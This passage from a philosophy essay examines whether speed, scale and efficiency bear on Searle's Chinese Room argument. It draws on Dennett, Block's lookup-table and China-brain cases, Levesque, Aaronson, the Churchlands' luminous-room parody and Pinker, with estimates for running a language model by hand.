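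The rule book is easier to imagine, but at 500 parameters to a page it still runs to 14 million pages, or 28,000 volumes of 500 pages each. A computer that produces seventy tokens a second is about a trillion times faster than the man, a much larger gap than the millionfold difference between Dennett's fast and slow twins.

These figures show that a man with a rule book could not pass for a native speaker, even after some practice. But Searle only needed the task to be possible in principle, and a patient enough clerk could do all 14 billion operations.

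The man knows even less in this example than in Searle's version, where the rules at least mention whole Chinese characters. In a language model, the first step replaces each token with a long list of numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic until the model produces the next token. No page of the rule book is about hamburgers, and the man could work for four centuries without seeing anything that looked like a word. Searle would say this confirms his point. Dennett could reply that the man would see only arithmetic whether or not the whole system understood Chinese, so what he sees is poor evidence either way.

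### Five knobs and a tickling demon

Hofstadter and Dennett thought we should test an intuition pump by changing its details and checking whether the intuition survives. They pictured a machine for generating thought experiments, with five knobs that control the simulation's material, how finely it copies the brain, its physical size, the size and nature of the "demon" who carries it out, and the demon's speed. Searle had chosen paper and symbols, a coarse level of concepts and ideas, a room-sized apparatus, a human-sized demon, and one operation every few seconds.

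In their view, these settings explain why readers side with the man. He is our size, speaks our language and works at our pace. The Chinese speaker he simulates answers once a century in symbols we can't read, so hardly anyone thinks to ask her opinion. This is the intuition claim about speed, made six years before "Fast Thinking".

The philosopher John Haugeland had proposed different settings. He imagined a woman whose neurons can no longer signal to one another. A tiny, extremely fast demon in her brain tickles each neuron exactly when its neighbours would have stimulated it. Her brain works as before and she carries on talking, though the demon knows nothing about her thoughts.

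Searle agreed that this woman understands what she says. He wrote that her neurons still have the right causal powers and only need some help. Hofstadter and Dennett then enlarged her brain to the size of the Earth, made the demon as big as a person, and slowed him to a human pace. They thought anyone who had sided with the woman before should still side with her. If her brain needed 10¹⁵ tickles for each second of normal activity and the demon managed one tickle a second, that second of activity would take him about 32 million years.

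Haugeland's case shows that Searle did not always judge a system by the ignorance of whoever was doing the work, but his two verdicts are consistent. He thought the woman understands because she has neurons, and she still has them at every setting of the size and speed knobs. To get from her to the Chinese Room, we have to replace the neurons with paper, the one change he thought mattered.

The enlarged brain is also awkward for Dennett. In 1981 he thought that slowing the demon gave us no reason to stop crediting the woman with understanding, but by 1987 he allowed us to deny that a slow machine has a mind. He could hold both views if slowness takes away only practical intelligence, so that the woman understands her own words but is too slow to avoid a lorry. In that case, "mind" in the later essay means something narrower than most readers would assume, and the slow twin may still understand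 Chinese.

### Getting a joke

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett tried to help readers imagine the program's complexity by giving it a difficult conversation. A questioner tells the room a joke about an Irishman whose first wish from a genie is a pint of Guinness. The glass refills itself however much he drinks. When the genie asks for his second wish, he orders another one. The program replies that it laughed in spite of itself but finds ethnic jokes in bad taste. Pressed to explain the joke, it says that nobody needs a second bottomless glass and the man is too stupid or drunk to realise this.

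To reply like that, a program needs information about beer and wishes. It also must track what people expect from a joke, why they might object to this one, and what the questioner is trying to find out. Searle never denied that the program could have this structure. Dennett complained that Searle discouraged readers from thinking about it, and that once they do, it is no longer obvious that nothing in the room understands the joke.

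The philosopher Stephen Clark took the dialogue as an attempted proof that such a computer would understand. Dennett (1993), in *Living on the Edge*, a reply to several critics of the book, denied claiming this. He had written that readers who "haven't the faintest idea" whether the system understands have already conceded enough. Searle's argument depends on the answer being obviously no, so a reader who is unsure has stopped accepting it. Clark had also dismissed the computers as "wholly imaginary". Dennett pointed out that Searle had introduced them, since his argument has to grant that a program could produce any conversation.

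I think Dennett's dialogue achieves the modest goal of getting readers to say "I don't know." It would be hard to achieve more with an imagined conversation. Language models now routinely explain jokes in real ones, and informed people still disagree about whether the models understand anything.

### Are more symbols still only symbols?

Searle first answered the point about size in a letter that Dennett quoted in the 1982 exchange. Searle wrote that however big the program is, a man with bits of paper is no different from a man alone, because the paper adds nothing to the powers of his brain. Dennett replied that nobody had said it did. According to the systems reply, the whole system understands, even if the man's own powers are unchanged.

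Dennett said that he understands English and his brain does not. Searle thought this was like saying "I digest pizza" while denying that your stomach does. Dennett suggested the verb "enjoy" instead, since a person enjoys pizza but it would be silly to look for the part that does the enjoying.

Searle's next answer was better. He accepted that a system can have properties that its parts lack, but he said this was irrelevant because neither the man nor the whole system has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. He insisted that the same was true of a system as big as the Library of Congress.

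Size alone can't refute that answer. Searle's premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics covers any amount of syntax, so if it is true of a ten-page rule book, it is also true of 28,000 volumes.

But the premise needs support, because adding more parts produces some properties and not others. Adding even numbers never gives an odd one, but water is liquid even though no single molecule is. Searle himself used liquidity, in the same exchange, to explain how neurons could give rise to thoughts. He therefore needed a reason to think that meaning in a system of symbols is more like oddness than like liquidity. His main reason was the room, and Dennett's point about size makes the room a less reliable guide.

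In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett added that we can't safely reason from small systems to large ones. A little brain activity doesn't understand Chinese, and neither does a slightly larger amount. If we kept adding activity and reasoning this way, we would conclude that a Chinese speaker's whole brain doesn't understand Chinese either. The philosopher David Cole made a similar point in a 1984 thought experiment, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew it was squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would wrongly find it incredible that together they produced someone who understood English.

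Searle could fairly answer that we know from our own case that brains understand, but have no such knowledge about rule books. The comparison with neurons therefore can't show that the room understands, though it still shows that one part's lack of understanding is weak evidence that the whole lacks it.

A realistic program's size is a stronger objection to Searle's other support for the premise, his claim that someone could equally well read the room's symbols as chess moves or stock-market predictions. Hofstadter and Dennett agreed that you can find anything in anything, even a Brandenburg concerto in a slice of birthday cake, if you may invent the code afterwards. But they denied that any fixed code would reveal an up-to-date representation of the world in a car engine.

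Codebreakers rely on the same constraint. Suppose someone replaces each letter of an English message with another letter, always in the same way. Five intercepted letters might fit thousands of words, but about thirty usually have only one sensible reading. If a program handles millions of conversations about restaurants, weather and politics, the meaning of its output is much more constrained. Anyone who wanted to read all that output as chess would have to keep changing how they decoded it.

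Searle could accept this and still say that the one good interpretation exists only for someone outside the room. By 1995, in an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he was arguing that even a machine's syntax depends on an outside interpreter, who decides to treat its physical states as symbols. So he can keep his premise, but he can't support it by saying that the shuffling fits every interpretation equally well. I think the argument from size doesn't refute the premise but makes it much less obvious than Searle took it to be.

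### The machine with an answer for everything

If a large enough store of information were sufficient for understanding, the ideal candidate would be a machine with a ready answer to every possible remark. Hofstadter and Dennett mention a small machine of this kind, the recorded voice that used to announce the time over the telephone. It answered at once in perfect English, but no one behind it understood the question.

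Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that, in principle, a machine could pass Turing's test by looking up stored responses. Ned Block worked out the idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Suppose programmers write out every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour-long test. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge responds, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

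Block thought his machine had the intelligence of a toaster, even though it would give sensible replies for the whole hour, and that any wit in its answers would belong to the programmers. If he is right, neither fast answers nor a vast store of information is enough for understanding, even when the answers are faultless. This doesn't contradict Dennett, who asked for the right program as well as enough speed. But it means he can't argue from the number of pages alone, because the pages also have to be organised in the right way.

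Nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn. After thirty exchanges there are 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole conversation, we would need ten billion times as many. The machine also couldn't answer instantly, because a signal travelling at the speed of light would take billions of years to cross a store that size.

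Block needed the machine to be only logically possible, because he was arguing against people who define intelligence by behaviour. The telephone clock is enough to support the narrower point that quick answers don't guarantee understanding.

### The adding room

The computer scientist Hector Levesque thought that the impossibility of such tables mattered more than philosophers had realised. In *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009), he replaced Chinese with arithmetic. A man who can't add sits in a room with a book. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he uses the book to find each total. Levesque asked whether any book would let the man do this without learning to add.

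One possibility is a table with an entry for every list. Each number can take 10¹⁰ values, counting those that start with zeros, and there are twenty numbers, so the table needs

(10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries.

This is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The man could instead use the method children learn at school, which needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. With it, he can finish a list in a few hundred small steps.

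If the people outside add one more number to the list, the table becomes ten billion times longer, while the man using the school method has only about ten more digits to add. The table's growth is combinatorial, because each new item multiplies the number of cases it must cover, whereas a new item only adds to the work of someone who has a general method.

Levesque argued that any book for producing sums that was small enough to exist would have to contain a method of adding, and that a man who memorised it would have learned to add. Searle assumed that a man could memorise the rules for Chinese without learning Chinese. Levesque thought this might be as wrong as assuming that a man could memorise the book for sums without learning to add.

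The comparison works well against the suspicion that a program could fake the whole performance with a few simple tricks, but less well against Searle. Suppose the book uses unfamiliar squiggles instead of digits. The man can produce correct sums without knowing that they are sums, and if someone asks him in English whether he can add, he says no. We can call what he does adding, because doing it correctly is all that adding requires, but that leaves open whether he understands what the squiggles mean. Dennett himself taught the readers of his 2013 book to operate a very simple computer, and one lesson he drew was that a machine can do perfect arithmetic without comprehending it.

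### Efficiency as evidence of structure

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used cases like these to develop a general reply to Searle. His field, complexity theory, studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length of the input. A method takes polynomial time if the number of steps for an input of n symbols grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². It takes exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. For an input of 100 symbols, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Theorists make the same distinction for storage.

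Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, summarize Aaronson's argument. People decide that someone else is conscious after a limited exchange of information, and Aaronson suggests 10²⁰ bits as a generous upper limit. Only finitely many exchanges fit within that limit, so a finite table could produce all the right responses. We therefore can't rule out a machine that passes the test just by asking what is computable. We have to ask what a machine of reasonable size could do in a reasonable number of steps.

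A giant table seems irrelevant to intelligence because it contains only stored responses. A compact program that behaved just as well couldn't store every response, so something else must explain its success. Aaronson suggested that we would have to explain it in terms of abstract representations and capacities for learning and reasoning, as we do with human conversation. On this view, the difference between polynomial and exponential growth might separate having a mind from lacking one. Aaronson found the idea interesting but was reluctant to endorse it.

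If the hand-run language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, most of them gibberish. The model has only 7 billion parameters. It memorises some passages, but it can't have a ready answer for every sensible question. It must be using regularities in language and in the subjects people write about, so we can be confident that it isn't Block's machine. We can't tell from its size alone whether using these regularities amounts to grasping what hamburgers are or only how people write about them.

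Aaronson's argument also has a technical difficulty. Polynomial and exponential growth describe what happens as inputs get longer without limit, but a conversation has to end. Once we fix its maximum length, the table has a fixed size, and the theory no longer classifies it as polynomial or exponential. I don't think this is fatal, because the argument can compare actual sizes instead, 10⁹⁰ conversations against 7 billion parameters. But that is a difference of degree, which makes it harder to see why a mind should begin at any particular point.

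Efficiency is not enough for a mind. A pocket calculator replaces a table of 10²⁰⁰ sums with a small circuit, and hardly anyone thinks it understands numbers. Searle could grant that a conversing program has an intricate internal structure and still deny that the structure means anything to the system. Aaronson's reply gives us good grounds for rejecting the comparison between a program and a table, and that comparison is one reason people find the room plainly mindless. But the reply doesn't show that a program's structure means anything to the system.

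### Counting steps and counting seconds

Šekrst and Skansi mostly accept Aaronson's argument but want to base it on a distinction between computing an answer and solving a problem. A lottery win may end your money troubles, but nobody would recommend the lottery as a general way of dealing with them. Similarly, they say, the giant table computes the right replies without solving the problem of conversation, and they think this is why it seems mindless. But they describe a real solution as elegant, efficient and self-sufficient, so their distinction relies on much the same idea as Aaronson's.

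They also revive an objection by the computer scientist Ian Parberry that Searle had imagined a world in which computation uses no resources. According to this objection, the man's table would grow exponentially with the length of the questions, and he couldn't search it quickly enough to satisfy anyone outside. This is a good objection to Block's machine, but Searle never said that the man was using a table. He started from Schank's program, which worked out answers from scripts, and he meant his argument to cover any program.

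Their more serious mistake is to confuse two meanings of "time". They claim that computational time fully represents real time, and they challenge readers to name an essential property of real time that it lacks. One such property is duration. In complexity theory, a program's running time is the number of steps it takes, regardless of how many steps the machine performs each second. By this measure, a program is no less efficient on a slower machine, so Dennett's fast and slow twins are equally efficient.

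A faster clock can't make a hopeless method practical, either. Šekrst and Skansi describe a conference with 400 philosophers, places for 100 of them, and a list of people who refuse to be housed together. They put the number of possible selections at 3 × 10²⁷, but the correct figure is about 2 × 10⁹⁶, which strengthens their point. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ selections a second would need about 10⁷⁸ seconds to check them all, and one a million times faster would still need about 10⁷² seconds.

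Šekrst and Skansi say that we would hesitate to call a zombie sentient if it took ages to reply. They are no longer talking about complexity here, since the zombie might be following a very efficient program on slow hardware. They seem to recognise this in their conclusion, where they say that slow and inefficient computation does not automatically imply a lack of consciousness.

The man with 28,000 volumes takes 14 billion steps to produce each token, and so does a chip running the same model. If the program's efficiency is evidence of understanding when the chip runs it, it is equally good evidence when the man does, although he needs 444 years for each token. Someone who thinks his slowness counts against the room needs a reason from outside complexity theory.

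## A magnet waved in a dark room

In electromagnetism, changing a rate does seem to change what we are dealing with. Waving a magnet up and down makes electromagnetic waves, and light consists of electromagnetic waves, but a magnet waved by hand gives no light to see by. Churchland and Churchland (1990) used this fact in *Could a Machine Think?* to parody Searle's argument. Scientific American printed their article in the same issue as Searle's, and each side answered the other.

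### The same argument about light

The parody is set in the 1860s, shortly after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light and electromagnetic waves are the same thing. A sceptic objects to Maxwell in Searle's style:

| | Chinese Room | Luminous room |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Programs are formal (syntactic). | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Premise 2 | Minds have mental contents (semantics). | The essential property of light is luminance. |
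| Premise 3 | Syntax alone neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it. | Forces alone neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it. |
| Conclusion | Programs alone neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. | Electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it. |
| Support for premise 3 | A man follows the rules and understands no Chinese. | A man pumps a magnet in a dark room and sees no light. |

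The sceptic's third premise is false, because light is just oscillating electric and magnetic fields. But it would have sounded sensible at the time. Churchland and Churchland mention some intelligent people who made similar mistakes. Bishop Berkeley couldn't see how waves in the air could amount to sound, and Blake and Goethe couldn't see how small particles could amount to light.

Maxwell's obvious answer is that the man is moving the magnet far too slowly. The sceptic replies that frequency is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything that Maxwell's own theory says light requires. Searle, by the Churchlands' account, treated speed the same way, insisting that a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. Maxwell could then say that the room really is full of light, but that the light is too feeble for us to see. The Churchlands think he would be right, but that his audience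 would laugh because the room is pitch-black. All he can do is deny the third premise, point out that the experiment shows nothing either way about the nature of light, and call for more research.

Maxwell had already calculated the speed of his waves from electrical measurements, and the result was within a few per cent of the measured speed of light. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz used sparks to make waves several metres long and showed that they reflect and refract as light does. We can tell that the sceptic's argument fails because we know these results. Nobody has comparable results about understanding, so readers today can judge Searle's third premise little better than readers in 1865 could judge the sceptic's. The parody shows that such a premise can be tempting and still be false, but it doesn't show that Searle's is false.

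### One wave a second

The wavelength of an electromagnetic wave is the speed of light divided by the frequency:

λ = c/f.

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a man who moves the magnet up and down once a second makes waves about 300,000 kilometres long, more than three-quarters of the distance to the Moon. Visible light oscillates at roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ cycles a second at the red end and 7.5 × 10¹⁴ at the violet end, with wavelengths between about 750 and 400 millionths of a millimetre. To produce red light, he would have to wave the magnet about 400 trillion times a second. The Churchlands say he is too slow by a factor of 10¹⁵, which is roughly right.

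This gap is larger than any difference in computing speed discussed so far. Dennett's twins differ by a factor of a million, and the man working a small language model by hand is about a trillion times slower than a computer.

The waves are also very weak. A strong magnet the size of a sugar cube, turned end over end once a second, radiates about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ watts. But stronger waves would still be invisible. Light arrives in packets of energy called photons, and the energy of each photon is proportional to the frequency. The pigment molecules in our eyes respond only if a single photon delivers enough energy. A photon from the magnet delivers hundreds of trillions of times too little, and the energy from many such photons doesn't accumulate in the molecule.

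Even so, slow waves obey the same equations as fast ones and can be useful. Until 2004 the US Navy signalled to submerged submarines at 76 cycles a second, on waves nearly 4,000 kilometres long. These waves are invisible, and the submarines needed a long aerial to detect them.

### Pinker's faster talker

Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, retold the story with speed as its main point. Waving the magnet by hand makes waves too slow for us to see as light. If we trust our intuitions, we wrongly conclude that rapid waves can't be light either. Pinker argued that Searle similarly slows mental computation so much that we no longer think of it as understanding, because understanding is ordinarily much faster, and that we then wrongly conclude that rapid computation can't be understanding.

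Pinker's conclusion here is about the fast case. Someone could accept every word of it and still deny that the slow room understands Chinese.

Pinker then imagines speeding the room up, so that we meet a person who seems to converse intelligently in Chinese but is really applying millions of memorised rules in fractions of a second. He doubts that we would be so ready to deny that this person understood Chinese. If the person had memorised a language model with 7 billion parameters and spoke at a normal rate of perhaps three tokens a second, they would be doing some 42 billion operations a second.

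Many people would probably credit a fast enough man in the Chinese Room with understanding Chinese, at least until they asked him in English what he had just said. If he didn't know, his speed would not answer Searle. The man in the dark room, by contrast, sees nothing only because his eyes can't detect such slow waves, so waving the magnet faster would let him see light.

If the fast talker could tell us in English what the conversation was about, we should probably agree that he understood Chinese. But then more than his speed would have changed, because the results of his rule-following would be reaching the rest of his mind.

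Pinker thinks that people are reluctant to use the word "understand" unless someone applies the rules of a language rapidly and unconsciously, and what they say connects with the beliefs of the whole person. Searle's man is slow, he follows each rule deliberately, and nothing he writes about hamburgers connects with what he believes about them. Speeding him up would fix only the first of these problems, or the first two if the rules became automatic.

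Pinker thinks Searle is only exploring facts about how English speakers use the word "understand". If people won't apply it to an exotic case that preserves the essence of the phenomenon, scientists can find another word or give this one a technical sense. He compares the room to an attempt to refute the claim that the elbow is a kind of lever by holding up a steel lever and announcing that the man holding it doesn't have three elbows.

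Treating the magnet this way has some merit. Some people reserve the word "light" for waves we can see and others use it more widely, and no physical prediction depends on who is right. But the choice of word matters little here because we already know what slow waves are like and what they do. We don't know whether anything in the slow room resembles what happens in a person who reads a Chinese sentence and understands it, and we wouldn't find out by choosing a word for the room.

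### Do symbols have causal powers?

Searle replied that the two cases are not analogous. He wrote that the explanation of light as electromagnetic radiation is "a causal story right down to the ground." Formal symbols have no physical powers, he argued, and a symbol, as a symbol, can cause only the next step in the program when the machine is running. Maxwell could ask his critics to wait for more research because electromagnetic waves had physical properties that nobody had yet discovered. Searle thought there was nothing comparable to discover about 0s and 1s, whose abstract properties are already well known.

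He also rejected the charge that he had assumed his third premise. He said he had spent little time arguing for it because he took it to be a logical truth, which no experiment could overturn.

Searle then argued that if syntax is purely abstract, it has no causal powers and is nothing like electromagnetism. If the Churchlands instead mean the physics of the machine that runs the program, he argued, the analogy is sound but doesn't support strong AI, since that physics is irrelevant according to strong AI.

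The usual answer here is that a running program is also a physical process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Boden went further in 1988, arguing that programs are not pure syntax because they make machines do things. She thought this gave them a "toehold in semantics", and that a robot's causal powers might enable it to refer to a hamburger.

Pinker has a good example of how a symbol can both carry information and have physical effects. A machine scans the rings in a tree stump and burns one mark on a plank for each ring. It then scans a smaller stump, from a tree felled at the same time, and sands off one mark for each ring. If the first tree had 80 rings and the second had 30, 50 marks remain, which is the first tree's age in years when the second was planted. The machine produces this correct result through ordinary physical steps.

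A computational functionalist can use this example to reject both of Searle's options. On this view, the pattern of physical causes and effects is what matters. That pattern is not an abstract object, nor is it specific to one material, since the tree-ring machine would do the same job in steel or in wood. Searle's second option wrongly assumes that any appeal to causes must be an appeal to the particular hardware.

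But the example doesn't refute his third premise. A person who knows how to read the 50 marks can learn the age of a tree from them, but Searle would say that they mean nothing to the machine. His critics have shown that symbols in a running machine have causal powers, but they still have to show that some arrangement of those powers produces meaning for the machine itself.

The tree-ring machine also exposes a weakness in comparing computing speed with frequency. If it burned one mark a year instead of one a second, the plank would have the same 80 marks after 80 years. Slowing the machine only delays the result. Lowering a light wave's frequency reduces the energy of its photons, and if it is lowered far enough, the wave can no longer act on an eye. Frequency is part of what distinguishes one wave from another, but a program is the same program at any clock speed. Pinker accepts something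 like this when he writes that differences between neurons and silicon affect how quickly and easily programs do various things, even if they don't determine exactly which things the programs do.

Anyone who argues that clock speed matters to minds the way frequency matters to vision therefore has to find an effect of speed other than delay. Dennett suggests the control of a body, which depends on the machine's surroundings. Nobody in the exchange over the magnet proposed an effect inside the machine.

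### Is the dark room lit?

What the magnet teaches us about the Chinese Room depends on what we match with understanding.

If "light" means electromagnetic waves of every frequency, the dark room contains light that our eyes can't detect. By analogy, the Chinese Room may understand Chinese even though we can't bring ourselves to believe it, which is the intuition claim. This comparison fits Pinker's remark about exotic cases that preserve the essence of a phenomenon.

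Now suppose understanding corresponds to visible light. The dark room has none, and the man could produce visible light only by moving the magnet hundreds of trillions of times faster. By analogy, the slow Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese, but a fast computer running the same program might.

If we are asking what light is, the physics favours matching understanding with electromagnetic waves of every frequency, since Maxwell discovered that visible light is one small part of a continuous range. Nothing new begins at 4 × 10¹⁴ cycles a second except the response of human eyes. Other animals' eyes have different limits, and bees can see ultraviolet light that we can't. So even the comparison with visible light doesn't support the absolute-speed claim. It suggests something closer to Dennett's view that speed matters relative to what the system has to deal with.

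One difference still makes the analogy awkward. We can check for slow waves with a suitable aerial, but a patient correspondent can't check for slow understanding in the same way. She can collect only the room's answers, and Searle granted from the start that those would be perfect.

### A slow brain the size of many worlds

Neither comparison fits the Churchlands' own opinion of the Chinese Room. They agree with Searle that it doesn't understand Chinese, even though their Maxwell is right to say that the dark room is lit. They praise the critics who insist that the appallingly slow room does understand, but only for refusing to accept the third premise.

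They object to the room's design, and they don't claim that it would understand if it ran faster. The man applies rules to symbols one after another, and they thought AI research had shown this to be the wrong way to do what brains do. They preferred networks of simple units that work at the same time, each adding up the signals it receives through connections of different strengths.

They argued for these networks largely on the ground that serial computers take far too long over tasks such as recognising an object, a point Dennett had also reported. If each of 1,000 units sends a signal to each of 1,000 others, the network has to do a million multiplications. A man doing one a second would need more than eleven days, while a million people could do them all in a second, with only the results left to add up.

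Searle replied with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English-speaking men who act as the units in such a network. None of them speaks Chinese, and he saw no way for the whole group to learn what any Chinese word means. The Churchlands answered that no neuron understands English, although a whole brain can. They also objected that the hall was too small, since a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with over 10³ connections each, and a fair simulation would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths.

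They added that if someone did assemble all those people and faithfully copied the pathways of a human brain, the result might be a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain". They thought we should assume by default that it would think, though they admitted there was no guarantee. This shows that they did not think slowness prevents understanding.

The Churchlands need the magnet only to show that we can't conclude a room is dark because it looks dark, or mindless because it seems mindless. That is enough to cast doubt on Searle's support for his third premise, and it doesn't commit them to any view about speed. They deny that the room understands for other reasons.

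Those reasons are weaker than they look. Searle pointed out that one worker can carry out any parallel computation step by step. The Churchlands can't easily dismiss this point if Dennett was right to count their work as a brand of strong AI, as he did in a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books. Suppose one man did the work of all 10¹⁴ people, taking a second over each connection. A single round of signals would take him about three million years. The Churchlands could reply that he is simulating a network rather than being one, and that thinking requires the units to work at the same time. But if what matters is the function the network computes, he computes it too, and they would have to give him the same benefit of the doubt they gave the crowd.

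## Beings too slow for us to notice, and a machine made of water troughs

The Churchlands imagined a crowd copying the pathways of a brain. Ned Block, who also devised the machine with a stored answer to every remark, had published a similar idea using the population of China in 1978, two years before Searle described his room. He considered the objection that such a system would be too slow to have a mind, and rejected it in a few sentences.

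### The nation of China

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* attacks the view that a mental state such as pain is whatever state plays the right part in a system of causes and effects. In the simplest version of this view, a "machine table" describes the whole system. Each entry gives the system's response and next state for a particular input and current state. Block's example is a machine that sells Cokes for ten cents and has two states. In the first, a dime buys a Coke and a nickel moves the machine into the second state, where another nickel buys a Coke. No functionalist thinks this machine has a mind, but those who hold the simple view think that a vastly longer table describes you, and that anything else it describes has a mind too.

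Block then supposes that the Chinese government agrees to run a human mind for an hour. Radios connect a billion citizens to an artificial body, and each citizen is responsible for one entry in the table. Satellites display a letter that stands for the current state. For example, when the letter is G and a particular input arrives, the citizen responsible for that entry sends the body its next output and changes the letter to M, while everyone else waits.

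Many retellings, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, have the citizens act as neurons and telephone one another. The difference affects speed because neurons work at the same time, while only one entry in a table applies at any moment. A larger population would allow a longer table without making the system faster.

Block doesn't estimate how slow the system would be. Suppose the table has to change state every thousandth of a second, about as long as a nerve impulse lasts, and a citizen needs a second to read the letter and respond. The nation then runs a thousand times too slowly. In its hour it completes 3.6 seconds of mental life, and at most 3,600 of the billion citizens do anything.

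A billion people are also far too few. If the body can send a thousand different inputs, they can cover only a million states, enough to remember any sequence of four letters but not five. *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a textbook chapter that retells the story with neurons, concedes that China has too few people and that the process could never run fast enough. It still treats the case as intelligible, and therefore as a fair test of functionalism.

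Block expects readers to doubt that the nation feels anything. If they are right, functionalism is too liberal, his word for a theory that attributes minds to things without them. But a functionalist could agree that the nation has no mind, attribute this to its slowness, and add a speed requirement to the theory. Block therefore needed to show that such a requirement was unjustified.

### The time-lapse film

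Block considers the objection that ordinary events would go by too quickly for the nation to detect, so we couldn't converse or play bridge with it. He replies that we might meet a race of intelligent beings who look almost inanimate to us. If we filmed them and sped up the film, we would see them conversing. They would be saying that they can make sense of us only by watching films of us greatly slowed down.

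Suppose these beings are a thousand times slower than we are. A remark that would take us three seconds takes them fifty minutes, so we could film it by taking one frame every forty seconds or so. To them, a day seems to last less than a minute and a half, and an eighty-year human life about a month. To follow our conversations, they would need a camera that takes 24,000 frames a second.

Block's reasoning is brief, but we can spell it out:

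1. We can suppose, without contradiction, that such beings exist and are intelligent.
2. If running at roughly human pace were part of what we mean by having a mind, this would be a contradiction, like supposing that a bachelor is married.
3. So human pace is not part of what we mean by having a mind.
4. The nation's slowness is therefore no reason to deny that it has one.

The first three steps are persuasive, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. We might discover that minds need speed, even though speed isn't part of the meaning of "mind". Similarly, we can suppose without contradiction that water contains no hydrogen, but chemists have found that it always does. Saul Kripke, whom Block cites in the same reply, made examples of this kind famous.

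The film also persuades us partly because of what it shows. Time-lapse film of a bean plant shows the shoot circling until it meets a pole, and few viewers conclude that the bean is intelligent. Speeding up a film can make a mind easier to notice, but we still need to see something like a conversation.

### The charge of behaviourism

Block then criticizes the objectors: "To take time scale as all important seems crudely behavioristic." An abridged text of the essay, *The China Brain* (1978), has "as at all important" instead. The added "at" makes the charge much stronger, since it would then apply to anyone who gave speed any weight. Block's argument supports the milder wording better, because it concerns people who treat the nation's pace as decisive.

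Behaviourists identify mental states with dispositions to behave, whatever is going on inside. Suppose two systems have the same internal organisation, but one is too slow to join our bridge game. Anyone who denies the slower one a mind for that reason is judging it by its behaviour. Elsewhere in the essay, Block makes the same complaint about people who would credit the nation with feelings because its artificial body behaves in complex and subtle ways. He thinks neither impressive behaviour nor slowness determines whether a system has a mind.

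The charge of behaviourism is fair against the objection about bridge, but not against everyone who thinks speed matters. A physiologist might believe that consciousness requires brain cells to influence one another within a few hundredths of a second. That is a claim about what happens inside the head, and she could hold it, rightly or wrongly, without being a behaviourist.

Block seems to rely on behaviour himself, since the filmed conversations are our only reason to think the slow beings are intelligent. But he has an answer in his discussion of the nation. Its designers built it to mimic us, and he argues that this explains its screams and winces better than pain does. Nobody designed the slow beings to mimic anyone, so their conversations are better evidence of minds. Block can therefore accept that the slow beings have minds and doubt that the nation does, for a reason unrelated to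 speed.

He also said that if the objection about slowness turned out to be right, he would switch to a version of the nation that works at normal speed. The laws of nature might rule out such a nation, but he needed it to be possible only in the broadest sense, as a way things could have been.

This faster nation helps test the intuition claim, that a system's slowness makes us deny understanding that may be there. Block admits that his case is vulnerable if someone can explain away the apparent absurdity of the nation's having a mind, and slowness is one possible explanation. If it were the whole explanation, our doubts should disappear when the citizens work a thousand times faster. But many people would still find it hard to believe that a billion citizens working at that speed had produced a toothache that none of them could feel, so slowness can't account for all of the doubt, though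 it may add to it.

### Whose pace counts?

Even so, the time-lapse film is about the best illustration of the intuition claim in the dispute. The slow beings do nothing differently when we speed up the projector, yet we stop treating them as inanimate objects and start listening to them.

The film doesn't affect the feasibility claim, that only sufficiently fast hardware can produce normal human behaviour. The slow beings can't play bridge with us, and Block doesn't say they could, only that their inability doesn't matter.

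How strongly his example counts against the absolute-speed claim depends on where someone sets the minimum speed and why. Choosing the speed of human conversation because it is ours would be arbitrary. The slow beings could just as reasonably choose their own pace, and much faster creatures could choose theirs and rule us out. Block calls a theory chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them, and he applies the word to the view that only creatures with brains can feel pain. A functionalist who added a deadline in milliseconds to every entry of the machine table would risk the same kind of chauvinism.

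A minimum speed based on the physics of consciousness wouldn't be chauvinist merely because human brains exceed it. Block's example can't rule out such a minimum, because he assumes that the slow beings are intelligent. If consciousness did require a certain speed and these beings were slower, they wouldn't experience the conversation we see them having on film.

### Slow company

Dennett is harder to refute in this way, because he sets no minimum speed and asks only whether a creature keeps up with its surroundings. The slow beings keep up with one another. When one asks another a question, the answer comes after what seems to both a normal pause. Dennett can therefore call them intelligent without saying the same of the nation of China, whose artificial body has to live among ordinary people. Block's example of a slow society doesn't answer the objection, which was about one slow system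 in a fast world.

But the beings would have to deal with the physical world as well as each other. Since we might meet them, they must live in our universe, where a cup takes less than half a second to fall from a table. To them, the fall would seem to take less than a two-thousandth of a second. They would have to survive as trees do, by being sturdy, because they would be too slow to get out of the way of anything.

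Dennett's wording leaves room for very slow creatures. In a sentence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says a practically intelligent creature must figure out "the relevant portions of the changing environment" fast enough to fend for itself. A falling cup is not very relevant to a creature that it can't hurt and that never needs to drink quickly.

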